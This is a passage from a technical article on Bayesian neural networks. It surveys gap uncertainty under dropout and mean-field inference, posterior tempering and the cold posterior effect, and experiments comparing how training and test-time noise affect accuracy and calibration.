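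where wᵢ is the random weight from hidden unit i to the output, aᵢ(x) is the summed input to that unit and b is the output bias. Each aᵢ is a linear function of x, so each squared term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. Such terms are convex, and so is their sum, which means that the variance anywhere between two points cannot exceed the larger of the two variances at those points. If the passes agree closely on both sides of a gap, they must also agree throughout the gap.

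Mean-field variational inference has a slightly weaker restriction. Along certain lines, such as those through the origin, the variance at points nearer the origin cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. Both restrictions arise because the weights are independent; correlated weights could make errors cancel near the data but not in the gap. When Foong and colleagues fitted the same network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, its uncertainty clearly rose between two groups of points, so the restrictions come from the approximations and not from the network or its prior.

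Deeper networks do not have this restriction. With two hidden layers, both methods can approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, but training may not find such a solution. In Foong and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation between the groups was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started from weights that gave high uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

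Later work was more favourable to deep mean-field networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found little uncertainty in the gap with one layer of 100 units but significant uncertainty with three layers, although less than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Poor uncertainty in gaps can do practical harm. Foong and colleagues tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly asks for the label of the example it is most uncertain about, on a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs. Each model started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more. The errors below are root mean squared errors, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

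| Model with one hidden layer | Examples chosen by uncertainty | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the exact method's error by two thirds, but it made both approximations far worse than random choice did. Mean-field inference never selected examples from many of the clusters nearest the centre of the data. Dropout's uncertainty stayed high for clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept selecting from them. With three hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty gave dropout a slightly lower error than random choice did, 0.38 compared with 0.43.

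### Comparison with Gaussian processes and sampled networks

In December 2025, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, returned to the question with a direct comparison. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a curve made of a sine wave and a random quadratic, and left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They then fitted three models:

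- A Gaussian process, which has an exact posterior once its settings are fixed
- A Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers, whose weights they sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo
- A network with two hidden layers of 32 units and Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.15

The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the outer points. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened by a similar amount inside and outside the gap.

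A second test used a surface with two inputs and left a hole in the training data at the centre, where the surface rippled. The dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. The Gaussian process became more uncertain in the hole, although it had only 500 training points to the dropout network's 10,000.

Djupskås and colleagues also repeated the dropout training from different random starts. The average prediction changed considerably from run to run, but the spread within each run stayed nearly constant across inputs. Combining the predictions from several runs widened the total spread in the gap and made it look more like that of the Bayesian models. Separately trained networks make similar predictions near the data, which they are all trained to fit, and different predictions elsewhere.

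Training the networks without dropout made the resemblance closer still. This suggests that the improvement came from the differences between runs, which a deep ensemble also uses, and not from the dropout noise. Using several training runs also removes the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that it needs only one.

The study's design limits how far the results apply. The problems were toy functions with one or two inputs, and the networks were small. The dropout network used rectified linear units while the sampled network used tanh units, so the activation function may account for part of the difference. The study did not report coverage or any other calibration score. It also used a Gaussian process that assumes a smooth function, which is not a neutral standard for every curve. Djupskås and colleagues write that rejecting the method fully would require further experiments,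 but their results agree with Foong and colleagues' finding that dropout misses uncertainty in gaps even in deeper networks.

The results seem to conflict with Gal's carbon dioxide example, in which predictions from different dropout passes spread widely far beyond the last reading. Verdoja and Kyrki's analysis may explain why. Far from the data, rectified linear units can have very large outputs, so dropping some of them changes the prediction greatly. The wide spread may therefore come from large activations rather than from the lack of data itself. In a gap between training points, the activations usually stay moderate, so the spread does too.

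In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) cite the 2025 comparison as evidence that dropout gives uniform uncertainty. They prefer mean-field variational inference, partly because, by their account, its uncertainty rises away from the data. The 2025 comparison does not support this preference, because its Bayesian network used sampling, not variational inference. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that variational networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and they add a separate calibration step.

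## Posterior temperature as a control on accuracy and calibration

The posterior temperature T is a single number that engineers can adjust to change how much the networks in a Bayesian average disagree. The noise in the weights increases with T. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, but many experiments have given better accuracy at lower temperatures, and the best temperature for accuracy is often not the best one for calibration. In these experiments, the noise is present at prediction time. Most methods also apply it during training, but the Laplace approximation adds it only after ordinary training has finished.

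### The tempered posterior

Tempering raises the product of the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Some papers use the inverse of T. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) uses λ for 1/T, and *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) uses β. A value of 10 in either paper means T = 0.1.

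At T = 0.1, each training example counts as much in the likelihood as ten identical copies would under Bayes' rule. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1. A cold posterior (T below 1) is therefore narrower than the Bayesian one, and a warm posterior (T above 1) is wider.

As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable weights. The Laplace approximation covers only one solution, so it becomes a single fixed network. Methods that collect networks from several solutions can still average different networks at a very low temperature, much as a deep ensemble does.

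In some sampling methods, T directly sets the amount of noise. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a sampler that repeats two updates, in simplified form:

m ← (1 − hγ)m − h∇U(w) + √(2γhT) ε

w ← w + hm

Here U(w) is −log p(D|w) − log p(w), m is the momentum, h is the step size, γ is a friction constant and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The sampler estimates the gradient of U from a small batch of examples. At T = 0 the noise term disappears, which leaves ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

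### Tempering only the likelihood

Some researchers temper the likelihood and leave the prior unchanged, so the posterior is proportional to p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w). In variational inference this amounts to putting a weight of T on the divergence from the prior. With the tempered likelihood, the variational bound is (1/T) E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖p), and multiplying it by T gives

E_q[log p(D|w)] − T × KL(q‖p)

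For Gaussian weight noise, the best variance for weight i then changes from about 1/(N hᵢ + 1/s²) to about 1/(N hᵢ/T + 1/s²). When the data determine a weight much more precisely than the prior does, this variance is nearly proportional to T.

The two forms of tempering are almost the same at low temperatures but differ at high ones. Take again the linear model with one weight, 100 training examples and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, and let the outputs average 2. The posterior of the weight is:

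| T | Whole posterior tempered | Only the likelihood tempered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Mean 1.98, standard deviation 0.01 | Mean 2.00, standard deviation 0.01 |
| 1 | Mean 1.98, standard deviation 0.10 | Mean 1.98, standard deviation 0.10 |
| 100 | Mean 1.98, standard deviation 1.00 | Mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.71 |

In this model, tempering the whole posterior changes only its width, whereas tempering only the likelihood also moves the mean towards the prior mean as T rises, so the data have little effect on the posterior when T is very high. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², tempering the whole posterior is equivalent to tempering only the likelihood with a prior of variance Ts².

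### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues named the cold posterior effect in 2020. They tempered the whole posterior of two networks: a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), and a text classifier that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each average combined 27 sampled networks for the image task and 7 for the text task.

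On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1, and stayed better down to T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. In both tasks, the posterior average at T = 1 did worse than a single network from ordinary training. Cooling the posterior from T = 1 also improved the Brier score and ECE, so it involved no trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

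Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors without drawing attention to them. Wenzel and colleagues list variational methods that gave the divergence from the prior a weight between 0.5 and 0.00001, and one sampling paper in which the low temperature came from a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

They then tested several possible causes:

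- **Sampling error.** On small networks with artificial data generated from the model itself, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1.
- **Noise from small batches.** Temperatures below 1 remained best with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images.
- **Too few networks.** They extrapolated the CIFAR-10 results to an unlimited number of networks. The NLL at T = 1 would have been 0.341, still worse than that of the cold posteriors.
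- **The width of the prior.** The effect appeared with every variance they tried for the Gaussian prior.
- **The size of the network.** In simple networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or made the layers wider.

These tests make a simple sampling failure less likely, but the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used networks with only ten units per layer.

### Sampling without data augmentation

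Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to networks of practical size in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They calculated every gradient from the whole training set, using 512 specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data and produced 720 networks. They did not use data augmentation, partly because randomly altered images do not give a valid likelihood.

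At T = 1, the sampled networks had an accuracy of 89.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks, 86.5% for mean-field variational inference and 83.4% for a single network. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues compared six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 sampled networks at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, but colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated, as measured by ECE.

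Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had themselves tested a CIFAR-10 network without augmentation and without batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They called the result slightly inconclusive but thought the effect remained, whereas Izmailov and colleagues read it as showing nearly optimal performance at T = 1.

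Neither group used augmentation on the film reviews, so it cannot explain their disagreement there. The studies did differ in their samplers and in the prior variance, which was 1 in the 2020 study and no more than 1/40 in the 2021 study. Wenzel and colleagues had found that changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, but they ran that test on CIFAR-10.

Ng and colleagues later measured the effect of augmentation on a CIFAR-10 network like the one in the 2020 study. They sampled it at nine temperatures and chose the best on validation data:

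| Method | Accuracy without augmentation | Accuracy with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sampled networks, T = 1 | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Sampled networks, best T | 89.9% | 92.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with augmentation and by 0.8 without it. The NLL fell from 0.343 to 0.229 with augmentation and from 0.333 to 0.319 without it. Augmentation therefore accounts for most of the cold posterior effect in this experiment, but a small effect remains without it.

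### Accuracy and ECE in the Laplace approximation

Pitas and Arbel tested whether any amount of test-time noise could improve calibration without lowering accuracy. They used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They used a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers for FashionMNIST, and a wider network with 22 layers for the other datasets.

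For each dataset, they trained ten networks in the ordinary way and fitted a Laplace approximation around each one. The width of this approximation depends on the Hessian of the loss, which is too large to store for a whole network. Pitas and Arbel used Kronecker-factored curvature, which ignores links between layers and represents each layer's curvature by two much smaller matrices. They chose the prior's width from the training data and tempered only the likelihood, which gives the weights the covariance

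(H/T + I/s²)⁻¹

where H is the approximate Hessian of the total training loss and s² is the prior variance. Each prediction averaged 100 random draws from this distribution.

As T fell, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. The coldest posterior, which is practically the original network without noise, almost always had the highest accuracy. The best NLL, however, could come from a cold posterior, a warm posterior or T = 1, depending on the dataset.

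In Pitas and Arbel's experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the temperatures that improved ECE lowered accuracy. FashionMNIST was the only dataset where they found no clear trade-off. The main runs used no augmentation, but adding it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

An advantage of the Laplace approximation is that its result at T = 0 must match the original network, so any difference at a higher temperature comes from the test-time noise. In Wenzel and colleagues' 2020 experiments, by contrast, the coldest average was more accurate than a single ordinary network. This is plausible because their sampler could collect several different solutions, while a Laplace approximation only adds noise around one. Pitas and Arbel's results therefore do not show that averaging in general fails to improve accuracy.

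Their prediction method may also have increased the loss of accuracy. They ran the full network with each random draw of the weights, although the Laplace approximation describes the loss well only near the trained weights. Treating the output as a linear function of the weights instead would keep each class's average score equal to the original network's at every temperature.

Pitas and Arbel note that their results agree with published experiments that used sampling. But they tested only noise added after training, so their results cannot show how temperature affects a network that trains with the noise, or whether the exact posterior has the same trade-off. The loss of accuracy also comes from this way of reducing confidence, since softmax temperature scaling reduces confidence without changing the predicted class.

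### Why calibration can improve in either direction

Colder posteriors improved ECE in the experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, but Pitas and Arbel had to add noise to improve it. Both results are possible because cooling usually raises confidence, which improves calibration when the averaged prediction is underconfident and worsens it when the prediction is overconfident.

Take again the yes-or-no classifier whose score averages 3, with a standard deviation of 2 across passes at T = 1. If the variance of the score is proportional to T, the approximation for averaging over a noisy score gives:

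| T | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% |
| 0.25 | 92.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 75.2% |

If such predictions are right about 93% of the time, the best temperature for calibration is about 0.25. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 then improves calibration, as does adding noise to a fixed network.

Izmailov and colleagues found that their sampled CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident on average at T = 1, while the single network was very overconfident. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, although both were less accurate and only approximated the posterior.

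### Curated labels and assumed label noise

One explanation for cold posteriors is that the labels in standard datasets are cleaner than the model assumes. In many image collections, several people check each label, so the labels that remain are unusually reliable. Laurence Aitchison proposed a version of this explanation in 2021, which Pitas and Arbel summarise.

For example, suppose a dataset keeps an image only if three independent labellers agree. If each would choose "cat" with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The correct likelihood for the label is then proportional to p³ instead of p, which is the same as tempering the likelihood with T = 1/3. T = 0.1 would require ten labellers to agree on every image, so curation alone is unlikely to explain very low temperatures.

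Kapoor and others argued more generally in 2022 that the usual softmax likelihood has no setting for how noisy the labels are, so it may assume too much noise, and a low temperature can compensate. They proposed a likelihood with an extra parameter for the noise.

The link between temperature and assumed noise is simplest in regression. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with variance σ², raising its likelihood to the power 1/T has the same effect on the posterior as assuming a variance of Tσ². If the assumed variance is ten times too large, setting T = 0.1 corrects it.

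Ng and colleagues' regression results fit this explanation. They assumed the same noise variance for every dataset and learned the temperature from the data. The learned temperatures were roughly 6 to 12 for concrete strength, where the mean squared error was about 0.08, and roughly 0.1 to 0.25 for building energy efficiency, where the error was about 0.002.

In classification, changing the likelihood is not enough to reproduce a cold posterior. Ng and colleagues write the tempered likelihood of each label as

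p(y|x,w)^(1/T) = p_T(y|x,w) × Σ_c p(c|x,w)^(1/T)

where p_T is a valid set of probabilities that add up to one. The remaining sum depends on the weights, so it acts as part of the prior. At low temperatures it favours networks that make confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever the labels are. A cold posterior can therefore be written as an ordinary Bayesian posterior only with a prior that depends on those inputs.

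Pitas and Arbel argue that temperature does more than correct the assumed label noise. They fitted simpler Laplace approximations, with equal noise in every weight, to ten networks with similar error rates before the noise was added. The networks shared the same dataset, prior and likelihood, but their test errors differed widely at some temperatures. Pitas and Arbel attribute this mainly to differences in the curvature of the loss around each solution. The experiment shows that the best temperature also depends on the approximation, but it does not rule out label noise as one of the causes.

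### Data augmentation as an explanation

Data augmentation changes the training data without adding independent examples, so the usual likelihood no longer describes how the data arose. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation, because the model is trained on more data. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) goes further and argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the error that augmentation introduces.

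If an invalid likelihood were the whole cause of the cold posterior effect, a valid one should make T = 1 best. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* with models that treat augmentation properly, including one whose likelihood they could compute exactly. The effect persisted. According to Ng and colleagues, Kapoor and others also corrected the likelihood for the number of augmented copies, but this did not remove the effect completely.

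Ng and colleagues varied the strength of augmentation on CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature fell slightly as augmentation became stronger. Together with the much larger gain from cooling when augmentation was on, this suggests that augmentation strengthens the effect but is not its only cause.

### Unsuitable priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard Gaussian prior was at fault. When they drew weights for the image network from this prior, each network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every image. People who use the prior would not consider such a network plausible before seeing the data, so the prior does not represent their beliefs.

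In 2022, Fortuin and others compared Gaussian priors with heavy-tailed ones, which make very large weights more likely. Ng and colleagues report that with a heavy-tailed prior, T = 1 became best for accuracy and NLL, so the cold posterior effect disappeared. But the predictions tended to be worse than those of a cold posterior with a Gaussian prior. Warmer temperatures tended to lower ECE.

The prior seems to matter less in other experiments. Izmailov and colleagues tested three priors on the film reviews and obtained accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin compared four priors, including two with much heavier tails than the Gaussian, on three image datasets. The prior made little difference to accuracy, NLL, ECE or the effect of temperature. They kept the settings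 of each prior fixed, so a better-tuned or more specialised prior could still help.

### Errors in the approximation

Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of inference method mattered much more than the prior. They tested temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001 without data augmentation, so augmentation cannot have caused the effects. Cooling strongly improved both accuracy and the uncertainty measures for mean-field variational inference, but gave mixed results for the Laplace approximation.

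Temperature mattered less for particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so they do not all find the same solution. Temperature had almost no effect on methods that push the weights apart and a slight effect on those that push the predictions apart. Particle methods also had the best overall results, often matching or beating a single ordinary network.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason based on a 2026 analysis by Odgers and others. Mean-field inference can underestimate the variance of the weights while overestimating the variance of the predictions, because it misses cases in which errors in different weights cancel.

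Suppose the data determine only the sum of two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and there are 100 observations with a noise variance of 1. The variances under the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation are:

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Mean-field, T = 1 | Mean-field, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
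| Difference between the weights | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

At T = 1, the approximate variance of each weight is about 50 times too small, but the variance of their sum is twice as large as it should be. Halving the temperature corrects the variance of the sum, so predictions improve on inputs like the training data. But on an unfamiliar input where the prediction depends on the difference between the weights, it takes the variance from 100 to 200 times too small. A temperature tuned on familiar data can therefore make estimates of epistemic uncertainty worse on unfamiliar inputs.

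Cheng and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1, so their 2026 results cannot show whether a warm posterior would have been better. They also chose training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accuracy over calibration.

### Underfitting and guarantees about test data

In 2024, Yijie Zhang and others argued that the cold posterior effect is a sign of underfitting, meaning that the posterior gives too much probability to weights that fit the training data poorly. Ng and colleagues derive a similar condition for tempering the whole posterior. The rate at which the expected test log-likelihood changes as 1/T increases is

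E_new[E[log p(D,w) | D and new]] − E[log p(D,w) | D]

Here log p(D,w) is the log-likelihood of the training data plus the log of the prior. The first term is its average over the tempered posterior after an update on one more observation, and the second is its average over the current tempered posterior. If a new observation would typically shift the posterior towards weights that also fit the existing data better, the expression is positive and cooling improves the test likelihood. At T = 1 the two terms are rarely exactly equal.

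This condition explains when cooling helps but not why the posterior underfits. Unsuitable priors, data augmentation and too much assumed noise could all cause underfitting.

T = 1 may not be best for a particular dataset even if the model is correct. Ng and colleagues show this with a Gaussian model whose true mean is zero. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, and n observations have an average of x̄, the temperature with the lowest expected NLL is

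T = n²x̄²/(n + 1)

With 100 observations, the best temperature is 0.25 if the sample mean x̄ is 0.05 and 3.96 if x̄ is 0.2. Its average over many datasets is 0.99, so Bayes' rule is about right on average in this example. But a colder posterior is better when x̄ happens to fall close to the true value.

Pitas and Arbel offer a different explanation, which is that Bayes' rule does not guarantee good results on test data. Researchers who want such a guarantee can use PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average test loss of networks drawn from a distribution q. One such bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

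test loss ≤ training loss + (T/n)[KL(q‖p) + log(1/δ) + Ψ]

where both losses are averages over q, and Ψ depends on the prior, the data distribution and T but not on q. At T = 1, the q that minimises the right side is the one that maximises the ordinary variational bound. But another temperature may give a lower limit on the test loss.

Pitas and Arbel calculated a related bound for classification errors on all four datasets. Both the bound and the test error fell as the temperature fell. They kept the trained weights at the centre of the distribution and changed only its width, so this result again concerns test-time noise. They acknowledge that PAC-Bayes bounds are often far above the actual error. The close match between the two trends supports their explanation but does not show that it accounts for cold posteriors in other methods.

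### Learning the temperature from data

Engineers usually find the best temperature by trying several values, which requires a separate sampling run for each. Ng and colleagues reduce this to one sampling run:

1. Add T as a trainable parameter, so that the network's probabilities become p(y|x,w)^(1/T), rescaled to add up to one.
2. Train the weights and T together by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the training data.
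3. Keep the value of T from the point in training with the highest likelihood on validation data.
4. Sample networks from the posterior at that temperature and average their predictions.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the learned temperatures were about 0.07 to 0.14. They gave an accuracy of 92.8%, the same as the best of nine temperatures, and an NLL of 0.232 compared with 0.229. The whole procedure took about 6 hours instead of 49.

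Training the weights and the temperature together was important. When Ng and colleagues instead set the posterior temperature to about 0.6, the softmax temperature that best corrected an ordinary trained network, the sampled networks had an accuracy of only 90.5% and an NLL of 0.286.

Applying the learned temperature twice can harm the predictions. Ng and colleagues used it both to sample the networks and to sharpen each network's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, this raised the NLL from 0.232 to 0.811, although the predicted classes did not change. In two of the three regression tasks, however, adjusting the outputs as well clearly improved the NLL.

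On the concrete data, the learned warm posterior improved the average NLL from 0.506 to 0.186 but raised the mean squared error from 0.075 to 0.082. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Ng and colleagues did not measure ECE and left learning a temperature for calibration to future work.

### Choosing a temperature for a metric or a purpose

The best temperature depends on what an engineer wants to optimise. In Ng and colleagues' Gaussian example, the best temperature for NLL averaged 0.99. The best temperature is zero for minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. Pitas and Arbel recommend plotting accuracy against calibration error over the whole range of temperatures, so users can see how much accuracy they would lose for a given improvement in calibration.

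The choice of temperature also depends on whether the aim is to make good predictions or to learn about the weights themselves. Ng and colleagues point out that statisticians who study misspecified models, which cannot represent the true process exactly, often recommend temperatures above 1. These statisticians want the posterior to concentrate on the best available weights as data accumulate, and a warm posterior can ensure this when Bayes' rule does not. Some also adjust T so that a 95% interval for a weight contains its best value in 95% of datasets.

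Concentrating the posterior on the best weights can make predictions worse. Suppose a coin is fair, but a model can only give heads a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Both settings are equally good, and a posterior concentrated on either has an expected NLL of 1.20. A posterior that weights them equally predicts 0.5, with an expected NLL of 0.69.

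## Experiments comparing kinds of noise and inference

The posterior temperature changes the amount of noise in a network. Engineers also choose where the noise enters, whether it stays on at prediction time, and which method approximates the posterior. In experiments comparing these choices, some kinds of noise improved both accuracy and calibration, some improved one and harmed the other, and some harmed both.

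### A broad comparison of training-time noise

In 2023, Ferianc and colleagues compared many kinds of noise on the same tasks. They switched the noise off for prediction, so the networks were not Bayesian, and the results show how noise during training changes the weights rather than the effect of averaging noisy predictions.

They tested 13 kinds of noise. Four were Gaussian noise added to the inputs, activations, weights or gradients. The other nine were dropout, DropConnect, label smoothing, MixUp, CMixUp (a version of MixUp for regression), AugMix, random crops and flips, ODS (which alters inputs to vary the network's predictions), and shrinking and perturbing all the weights from time to time.

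Each kind of noise had a strength and a probability of being applied to each batch of examples. The tasks were classification of images, text and tables, and regression on images and tables. One image regression task was to predict a person's age from a photograph of their face.

Ferianc and colleagues first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise, then kept them fixed and ran 50 trials to tune each kind of noise. They chose the settings with the lowest NLL on validation data, because NLL reflects both accuracy and calibration. They tuned from a single random start, then trained each chosen network from three different starts. They calculated ECE with ten bins.

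### Results on clean images

Twelve of these kinds of noise apply to image classification. On CIFAR-10, seven of them clearly lowered the error of an 18-layer network, but several of the seven also raised its ECE. The table gives the main results for clean test images and for versions with added blur, snow, fog and other corruptions:

| Noise during training | Clean error | Clean ECE | Corrupted error | Corrupted ECE |
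|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 0.040 | 32.3% | 0.164 |
| Random crops and flips | 5.4% | 0.019 | 27.9% | 0.159 |
| AugMix | 7.5% | 0.012 | 18.8% | 0.063 |
| Dropout | 8.9% | 0.045 | 29.9% | 0.189 |
| Gaussian noise on weights | 10.5% | 0.065 | 30.8% | 0.215 |
| Gaussian noise on activations | 11.4% | 0.055 | 30.7% | 0.188 |
| MixUp | 11.0% | 0.054 | 28.4% | 0.073 |
| Label smoothing | 11.9% | 0.051 | 31.6% | 0.095 |

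Gaussian noise on the weights is a clear example of noise that raises accuracy but worsens calibration. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points with the noise. If the networks were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE, which rose from about 92% without noise to about 96% with it. This fits the analysis of weight noise in a linear classifier, where training can reduce the noise penalty by making predictions more confident.

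Label smoothing had a much larger effect on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the error from 44.7% to 42.5% but raised ECE from 0.058 to 0.216. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, error fell from 54.2% to 52.5% and ECE rose from 0.164 to 0.295.

Shrinking and perturbing the weights cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 44.7% to 35.9% and raised ECE from 0.058 to 0.091. NLL still improved from 1.85 to 1.60, because the network had become much better at telling the classes apart.

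In other cases both accuracy and calibration improved. Random crops and flips lowered error and ECE on all four image datasets, as did AugMix. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, dropout lowered error from 16.3% to 13.8% and ECE from 0.131 to 0.053. Without noise, this network was right 84% of the time, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. Dropout therefore had far more overconfidence to remove than on CIFAR-10, where ECE without noise was only 0.040.

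Noise on the gradients harmed both on CIFAR-10, with an error of 16.4% and an ECE of 0.060.

*Robustly representing uncertainty in deep neural networks through sampling* (2016) examines networks that draw random samples at prediction time, where the choice between noise in units and noise in weights also arises. Among the training-time methods that Ferianc and colleagues tested, dropping units gave a lower average error and ECE than dropping connections on all four image datasets, though the differences in ECE were small on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

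### Rankings on clean and corrupted images

Ferianc and colleagues checked whether the kinds of noise that did best on clean images also did best on corrupted ones. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Averaged over the four image datasets, tau was 0.857 for error and 0.496 for ECE. This means the rankings agreed on about 93% of pairs for error but only about 75% for ECE, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

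The agreement for ECE also varied widely between datasets. It was perfect on SVHN but close to chance on TinyImageNet (tau = 0.118). The results for dropout show why agreement was low there. On clean TinyImageNet photographs, dropout lowered the error from 54.2% to 43.3% and ECE from 0.164 to 0.103. On corrupted photographs, it still lowered the error, from 75.7% to 69.3%, but raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.201.

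On black-and-white sketches of the same 200 classes, nearly every network was wrong more than 80% of the time. Dropout had an ECE of 0.347, compared with 0.087 without noise. Label smoothing, which had the worst ECE of all the methods on clean photographs, had the best on sketches, at 0.053. This is probably because it lowered confidence on all images, which harms calibration when the network is right half the time but improves it when the network is nearly always wrong. A good ECE on sketches is therefore not evidence that the network detected that they were unfamiliar.

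### Combined noise and other kinds of data

Combining AugMix with random crops and flips, using the settings already found for each, lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 4.8% with an ECE of 0.013. On TinyImageNet, the same pair gave an error of 37.2% and an ECE of 0.040. Adding dropout to them left the error almost unchanged at 37.4% but raised the ECE to 0.131. Tuning the combined settings jointly for another 50 trials did not help on average, probably because 50 trials were too few for so many settings.

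The trade-off was milder outside image classification. On tabular data, almost all kinds of noise improved ECE and NLL while leaving the error about the same. On text, about half of them lowered the error, and dropout and label smoothing were among the best. The best noise often differed between kinds of data. Settings usually transferred well between image datasets, but less well to a different network or between regression tasks.

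Ferianc and colleagues also measured error and ECE at many settings of the weights around the training path. The region of low error was wider than the region of low ECE, and the two were not aligned. Dropout and AugMix made error change more smoothly along the path but rarely did the same for ECE. Training can therefore reach weights that are better for accuracy than for calibration.

### One noisy pass and many averaged passes

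Test-time noise does two things: it disturbs each prediction, and averaging then smooths out the disturbances. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two. The task was to tell real political photographs from AI-generated ones. Gardoș trained two networks with dropout on 2,800 images and tested them on 600, first with dropout off, then with a single noisy pass, and then with the average of 20 noisy passes:

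| Network | Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Dropout off | 97.0% | 0.067 | 0.0114 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | One noisy pass | 98.7% | 0.055 | 0.0125 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Average of 20 passes | 96.5% | 0.072 | 0.0135 |
| ResNet-18 | Dropout off | 93.0% | 0.138 | 0.0411 |
| ResNet-18 | One noisy pass | 95.3% | 0.090 | 0.0454 |
| ResNet-18 | Average of 20 passes | 92.7% | 0.139 | 0.0427 |

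A single noisy pass had the best accuracy and ECE, but a worse Brier score than prediction with dropout off. Gardoș concludes that improvements credited to Bayesian averaging may come from the noise itself.

EfficientNet-B4 with dropout off had a 3% error rate, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.067, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Averaging predictions lowers confidence further, so it could not be expected to improve calibration here.

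The accuracy differences are less reliable. When Gardoș varied the number of passes in a separate analysis, EfficientNet-B4 with 20 passes was 98.2% accurate instead of the earlier 96.5%. That gap is about as large as the apparent advantage of a single noisy pass over dropout-free prediction. Averaging again raised ECE, from 0.044 with one pass to 0.060 with 50 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.089 to 0.128 for ResNet-18, while the Brier score improved for both.

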